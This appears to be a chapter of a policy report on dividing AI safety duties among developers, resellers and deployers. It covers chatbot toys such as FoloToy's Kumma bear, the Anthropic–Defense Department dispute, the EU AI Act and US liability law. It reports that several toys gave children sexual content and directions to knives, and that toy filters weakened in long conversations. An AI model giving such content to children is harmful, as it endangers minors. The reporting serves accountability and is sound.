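OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (2025) that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies. Futurism reported that FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma but then stopped sales of all its toys.

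OpenAI took one day to respond to the public report, but that doesn't show how quickly it could detect the problem itself. Outsiders found the problem by buying the bear and talking to it. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to catch harm to minors. Any flags they raised on Kumma's conversations had not led to a suspension before PIRG published. A classifier could easily miss such a case, because a conversation about sexual fetishes looks like an adult's unless the software knows it came from a teddy bear.

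FoloToy resumed sales later that month after what it called a "full week" of review and testing, but it is less clear whose AI model it used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the models on FoloToy's website and concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. Neither company confirmed this. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* also found the bear on sale, but reported that FoloToy's website now listed a chatbot from a different supplier, Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

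In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, even though FoloToy was advertising GPT-5.1. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore considers several explanations, including false advertising and a new account under another name. If the bear had moved to Coze, OpenAI's ban could have worked and the toy would still have contained an AI chatbot.

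Kumma did improve, and Harding reports that by December 2025 it no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light a match in PIRG's tests. A year after the first report, it cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause in sales as the company's own choice and says that owners cannot change the new safeguards. The suspension, the publicity, a newer model and FoloToy's own filters could all have contributed to the improvement, and no test has separated their effects.

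### Identifying the customer

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because it knew FoloToy was a customer. Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, China, advertised its talking bunny for young children as using GPT-4o mini. PIRG found in December 2025 that the bunny would discuss sexual kinks. But OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from the company's domain. The toy might have reached the model through an intermediary, or the advertisement might have been wrong. Alilo promised a review, but in PIRG's 2026 tests the bunny again gave sexually explicit advice.

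PIRG also tested how much information developers ask for before they provide access. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking under 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that one of the platforms was Anthropic's, so the question about minors did not prevent PIRG from building the chatbot there.

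NBC News found another gap in Anthropic's process, which required organisations to accept additional terms before offering a product to minors but never showed those terms to customers who signed up as individuals. Google's stricter rule barred its models from any service likely to attract users under 18, but PIRG found five toys advertised as using Google's models and more than 20 advertised as using OpenAI's. Some of the advertisements misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, so these counts may include toys that used neither company's models.

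R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Landymore that an AI company should at least keep a list of customers who say they are making products for children. Besides helping with investigations, the list would let the developer apply stricter filters to every account on it, much as Flock decided to make its audit tools compulsory. A toymaker could still lie, but the developer could ban it for lying. Honest declarations would also give the classifiers context they lack, helping them flag conversations on a toy's account that would be acceptable on an adult's.

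### How well customers test their products

Toys offer some evidence of how well companies test the products they build on these models. Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave sexually explicit answers, and one of them, the GoLabs AI Panda, also gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Daily Voice reports that both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged this weakness in its own safeguards in August 2025, so any toymaker that read the statement could have tested for it.

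Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit group that reviews products for families, found that every toy it tested had some protections, but 27% of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Some of the makers may have tested their toys without publishing the results.

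These figures don't show how often a child will hear something harmful in ordinary play, because testers deliberately ask difficult questions. They also don't represent banks or hospitals, which have more expertise and more to lose than a company selling a cheap toy online. For businesses in general, most of the evidence is self-reported. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that staff reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that staff checked a fifth of it or less. Even full review may provide less protection than it appears to. The supervisors who reviewed Draft One reports gave them lower marks for accuracy but approved them just as often.

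Rather than wait for toymakers or developers to improve, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay in November 2026 to suspend sales of AI toys until independent tests show they are safe. A retailer can remove a toy regardless of which model the toy uses, which no single developer can do.

### Police and military customers

Developers and their resellers also limit what public authorities may do with their models. In May 2024 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, barred US police departments from using them for face recognition. It also barred police worldwide from using them for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

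The ban came shortly after Axon announced Draft One, but it did not cover AI-written reports. Police could also still buy face recognition from Clearview AI and other specialists. Unlike most of the safeguards in Draft One, the ban cannot be switched off by a police chief. But it is a rule in a contract, so Microsoft has to notice when someone breaks it.

The US Defense Department had far more power to resist. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026). This threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the department.

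Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life. A developer has relevant knowledge because it tests how its models fail and sees attempted misuse across thousands of customers, whereas a single agency sees only its own cases.

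The department objected to a private company deciding how the military may use a lawful tool. Elected politicians and courts can hold the department to account, whereas voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. Public bodies also need to know that a supplier won't change its terms during an operation. Mountain View's police had a smaller version of this problem with Flock's nationwide search setting.

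The case for a developer's restriction depends largely on its basis. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and it would be reckless to sell a model for a task it expects the model to fail. It has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, and legislators should settle that question. But a company's refusal to sell does not stop a government from buying elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day of the designation. Punishing a supplier for its terms goes much further than choosing another, and it may discourage other developers from setting limits for sound technical reasons.

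Anthropic sued in March 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Anthropic's published November 2026 policy still prohibits customers from using Claude to track people without their consent or to operate weapons.

However, the policy lets Anthropic agree to different terms with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. This gives both sides room to compromise, but the published policy may not describe what a particular agency can do. Voters can't judge the compromise unless the agency or Anthropic releases the contract.

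### What developers could hand over with a model

Most customers have to judge whether a model suits their product without knowing how it was tested or where it fails. Some laws require developers to provide documentation of a model's abilities and known faults, but this doesn't show whether a particular product will be safe.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems, a supplier can develop a component without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier records its assumptions about the car, such as how quickly another system will react to a fault. The carmaker must then check that those assumptions hold for its own design, and change something if they don't.

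*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into the case for their own product. Developers do not currently make safety cases for their models available to customers.

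For a model like the one in Kumma, the developer might state that it tested only for adult users and conversations of no more than 20 questions. A toymaker would see at once that its product meets neither condition. It could then add its own filter, pay for new tests, or shorten the toy's memory, as Miko's makers did.

Numbers would make the document more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives an unsuitable answer to 0.5% of difficult questions and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one such answer grows with every question, reaching about 5% after 10 questions and 63% after 200. The risk of misuse similarly grew for cities that shared plate data with more departments. A toymaker that tried only ten questions would probably see no problem. The real risk in a long conversation could be higher than these figures, because a model's safeguards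 may weaken over time.

A developer could also use such a document mainly to protect itself. Like Taser's manufacturer with its warnings, an AI developer could list so many assumptions that every accident involves a breach of at least one. The document would have to contain a manageable number of assumptions that customers can test, and the evidence for them. Developers might reasonably keep some details from the public, because a precise account of where safeguards fail would also help people who want to get around them.

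### Models that the developer cannot withdraw

Developers can monitor and suspend customers because customers normally send their requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't see what people do with those copies, suspend a user, or force anyone to install a safer version. A licence can prohibit certain uses, but it relies on users keeping their word, and the developer may not know who they are.

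A skilled user can remove many of a model's trained refusals with further training. The developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. After that, whoever runs the model controls it. This is often a hosting company or a vendor, since a police department with eight officers is unlikely to run its own servers. A hosting company can monitor and suspend customers much as OpenAI does, but a banned customer can download the same model and run it elsewhere.

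Open weights also make operators less dependent on the developer. A developer can't withdraw a copy that an operator already has, or replace it with a version that behaves differently. Independent researchers can examine the model without asking permission. A police vendor could test one version on several hundred recordings, keep using that version, and let a court-appointed expert run the same test years later. Draft One's customers can't do this, because Axon can replace the model behind it.

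## How laws divide duties between developers and deployers

A developer's contract binds only its customers, usually on terms the developer wrote, while a law can impose duties on every company in the chain and on the operator at the end. Most laws written specifically for AI date from 2024 or later, but American courts hearing claims for harm will often start with much older rules about what a manufacturer must tell a buyer.

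### Warning an expert buyer

American manufacturers must warn of dangers that they know or should know about and that users would not recognise for themselves. The warning normally has to reach the person at risk, but courts make exceptions when someone more expert stands between the manufacturer and that person.

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug usually has to warn only the doctor, because the doctor can understand the warning, examines the patient and owes the patient a duty of care. The sophisticated-user doctrine goes further and excuses manufacturers from warning professionals about dangers already known in their trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a technician sued over a toxic gas that forms when air-conditioning refrigerant is heated. California's Supreme Court rejected his claim because technicians with his training should have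 known of the danger, whether or not he did.

A supplier can sometimes rely on a buyer to pass warnings on, but the California Supreme Court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, that this reliance must be reasonable.

Police departments that buy AI are experts in policing rather than in AI, though on paper they look like expert buyers. Refrigeration technicians take an exam that covers the dangers of refrigerants, but officers who use report-writing software take no equivalent exam, and what they learn about a model's faults may be out of date after the next update. A court deciding what a department with eight officers "should have known" about a language model has no settled body of trade knowledge to consult.

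The person a police report describes also has no one to read warnings on their behalf, as a doctor does for a patient. An officer who suspects someone of a crime has different priorities. If a court still treats the department as an expert, a long list of warnings can protect the vendor without changing what officers do, much as Taser's warnings helped its manufacturer in court.

Courts have some ways to avoid this result. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A claimant could therefore argue that the software should have withheld a doubtful sentence instead of advising officers to check everything. The law is less settled on whether AI software is a product. Hilbert (2026) reports in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that most courts dealing with digital products have examined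 individual design features, though at least one decision treated a whole chatbot as a product.

### The EU AI Act and a small police force

An eight-officer municipal police force in an EU country might buy software that drafts reports from body camera audio. If the vendor built the software on another company's general-purpose model, the EU AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" of the system, the other company the "provider" of the model, and the police force the "deployer". These are the main articles that divide duties among them.

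| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Vendor of a high-risk system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy, known risks, human checks and logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 25 | Anyone who rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Taking over the vendor's duties | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Operator of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping logs | 2 December 2027 |
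| 27 | Public bodies and some private operators of high-risk systems | Assessing the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Telling companies that build on the model what it can and can't do | 2 August 2025 |

Under these articles, the developer is meant to inform the vendor, the vendor to instruct the police force, and the force to assign someone to watch for the problems described in the instructions. But the first four articles apply only if the system is high-risk or becomes so.

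The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list the five high-risk uses under the heading of law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation. The list does not include writing reports.

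The closest examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance also suggest that software that only drafts reports would probably fall outside the high-risk category, although the Commission does not discuss such software. Case-management software, number plate readers and gunshot detectors are all outside the category. So is software that transcribes interviews, even if it flags changes in tone, as long as it draws no conclusion about truthfulness and does not amount to emotion recognition.

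In that case the force has no right to instructions under Article 13 and no duty under the Act to assign a reviewer, keep logs or assess the effects on people's rights. The developer must still inform the vendor about the model, but the Act doesn't require the vendor to pass that information on. The force must now only support its officers' understanding of AI, whereas until July 2026 operators had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Data-protection law for police still applies, but California's much narrower SB 524 would do more to help a defendant find out where a false sentence came from, because it requires police to keep the first AI draft.

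### When the police force becomes the provider

Now suppose a sergeant adds a one-sentence standing instruction for the software to rate how well each witness's account fits the known facts. The Commission's high-risk examples include systems that judge a witness's credibility in this way. Under Article 25, the police force becomes the system's provider because it has given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. It would have to set up risk management, write technical documentation, check that the system conforms to the Act and register it. A force of eight officers could not realistically do this, and the sergeant might not know that the instruction had created these duties.

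The force might turn to the vendor for help. The EU amended Article 25 in 2026 through a law called the digital omnibus, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

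That exception is fair to a vendor that never designed its software to judge witnesses. It also allows a single line in a manual to leave the police force with every duty and no right to the vendor's help. A vendor could make its software reject instructions to judge witnesses, but the exception requires only the line in the manual.

The articles work better if the vendor itself sells a witness-rating feature, because the vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system and must supply instructions. It must also have a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information and technical access it needs. The agreement is required even if the developer releases the model with open weights.

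The force's own duties would still be demanding. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the force has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the vendor and the authorities. Its rights assessment must describe who could be harmed, how, and what the force would do about it. The force may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor, and the EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire to simplify the work. These provisions make the assessment manageable for eight officers, but also make it easy to copy the vendor's answers.

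### The new dates

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them six days beforehand. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules for police systems and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

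Public authorities have longer to comply when a system is already on the market. If the vendor puts its witness-rating feature on sale before December 2027, it and the police force have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, so a vendor that improves its product could face the duties sooner than if it had kept the old model.

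Article 53 was not postponed and has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not give an injured person a general right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

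A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The vendor can be liable for the finished software, and the model's developer for a defective component. Both remain responsible for later defects within their control, including those caused by an update or the lack of a necessary security update.

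The directive is stricter than the American doctrines on expert buyers. According to its preamble, a warning alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. If a false sentence in a report leads to a wrongful arrest, the arrested person could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder and the earnings lost because of it, but not for a night in a cell alone. The directive doesn't cover the police force's own carelessness, so a claim against the force would depend on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI.

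### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions in 2024. It would have required both developers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. Businesses objected, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). A judge halted enforcement later in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

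The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law drops the earlier requirements for risk management and impact assessments. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the court's order also covers replacement laws, so xAI's lawsuit could delay enforcement.

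The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. Developers must give operators documentation of a tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and tell them about important updates. Operators must tell people that they use the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the operator must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review to the extent commercially reasonable.

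The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. This is a far better definition than "a human in the loop". But it is hard to show that a reviewer met this standard, since even the experienced supervisors in the Draft One study did not act on their doubts.

This law probably does not cover police reports either. Policing is not a listed field, and the law excludes tools that people use solely to draft or summarise information for human review in administrative work.

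Another exclusion exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output for them. A developer that bans all such uses but rarely enforces the ban might therefore avoid duties that apply to a developer that allows them under conditions, as Anthropic does. Those conditions probably protect people better than a rarely enforced ban, so the exclusion could discourage the more useful policy.

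If someone sues over discrimination, courts must divide liability according to each party's fault. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* adds that a developer is liable only when customers use its tool as it intended, documented, marketed or agreed. A contract can't make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This gives small operators some protection, because they might otherwise have to accept such a clause to get the product.

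### Laws aimed at the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

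Only the developer can carry out most of these duties, because nobody else can inspect a model before its release or knows how the company secures it. But these laws do little to inform police departments about everyday errors. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses and general restrictions, but not to report how often the model invents a detail when it summarises a noisy recording.

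The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would cover ordinary harm as well. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Operators would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A police department that used an unmodified product carelessly might therefore face no claim under the bill, though other laws could apply.

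The Trump administration wants fewer state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects the Colorado case to a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and to a March 2026 legislative framework. An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order also called for federal legislation to override conflicting state laws, except those on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. States may therefore have more freedom to regulate thousands of police departments than the few companies that supply their models.

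### An airline and its chatbot

Operators sometimes try to avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

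In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. A British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one page of the website over another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

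The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Whoever built the chatbot was not a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. But the customer did not need to find out who had built the chatbot or why it failed, because choosing to put it on the website was enough to make Air Canada liable.

California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Foreseeability could become the main dispute as AI agents do more on their own. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent chooses how to reach a goal, so its user may not be able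 to predict what it will do. A model's account of its own reasoning is also unreliable evidence of why it acted.

American courts are also considering whether vendors are liable for their customers' decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, although Hilbert describes the case as having held a company liable. If the theory succeeds, vendors that make part of a customer's decision will share responsibility for it.

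### Three ways to divide the duties

Those who would put most duties on developers argue that one developer can correct a fault for thousands of operators at once, and has more money and technical skill than nearly all of them. They also argue that making developers pay for the harm their models cause would give them a reason to find faults before release. The AI LEAD Act comes closest to this position.

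Developers see little of what their customers do. A developer liable for every misuse would have to monitor customers' work much more closely, or stop serving small organisations in risky fields. Police, hospitals and schools would have good reason to object to the monitoring, and the smallest might lose access. A developer of open-weight models could neither monitor its users nor refuse to serve them, so it might stop releasing the models.

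The argument for placing duties on operators first is that they decide whether to use AI at all. They choose the task, know the people it affects and can reverse a bad decision. An injured person can also identify them easily, as Moffatt could. Public bodies answer to voters, which was one argument against Anthropic's limits on military use.

But an operator can't correct a fault inside the model, and may be unable to find it. In theory, it could ask the vendor for a lower price or a promise of compensation in return for carrying the risk. A large bank might manage that, but a police force with eight officers will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract, so the force or the person harmed would bear the losses from the vendor's mistakes.

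Reed et al. and Hilbert both favour dividing responsibility according to what each party knew and did. Hilbert traces the human choices made in setting the model's training objective, training it, deploying it, using it and monitoring it after release. A party's share of liability would then depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. The principle is fair and gives every party a reason to take care.

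Its main weakness is that someone has to prove each party's share of the fault. Hilbert acknowledges that existing law does not settle how to apportion fault when many companies build one system, or how to prove fault inside an opaque model. Each party can blame the others, and the injured person usually has the least information and money to rebut them.

The result then depends on what happens when one party can't pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court sets damages at $100,000 and attributes 50% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the developer, but the operator has no money.

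| Rule | Vendor pays | Developer pays | Injured person receives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each party pays only its own share | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| The injured person can collect everything from any liable party, here the developer | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Lawyers call the second rule joint and several liability. The developer can then try to recover $30,000 from the vendor, but it is unlikely to get anything from the operator. The rule protects the injured person but moves much of the burden back to the richest company, often the developer. The EU directive applies joint and several liability among the companies it covers, while Colorado's law does not extend it beyond what existing state law allows. Two systems of shared duties can therefore produce very different results for the same victim.

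### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who is most responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's responses and can then revise their own. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable.

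The finding supports placing strong duties on developers, but not only on them. It also shows that many informed people see a mismatch between those who can reduce AI risks and those who would suffer from them. Saeri and colleagues warn that this mismatch weakens the incentive to act, which is a reason to create a legal one.

A survey like this can't show which division of duties would prevent the most harm. The experts didn't compare the costs of a safer model and better checking in thousands of organisations. The definition of responsibility they used also combined three things: who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An operator might score high on one and low on another. The experts were not a random sample, and part of their agreement may come from reading one another's arguments. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which may use AI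 products, funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

The kind of risk matters too. The experts rated familiar risks such as false information, but they also rated AI-enabled weapons, extreme concentrations of power and unsafe competition between developers, most of which a local operator can do little about. An expert who wants developers to act first against AI-enabled weapons could still hold a police chief responsible for a report that nobody checked.
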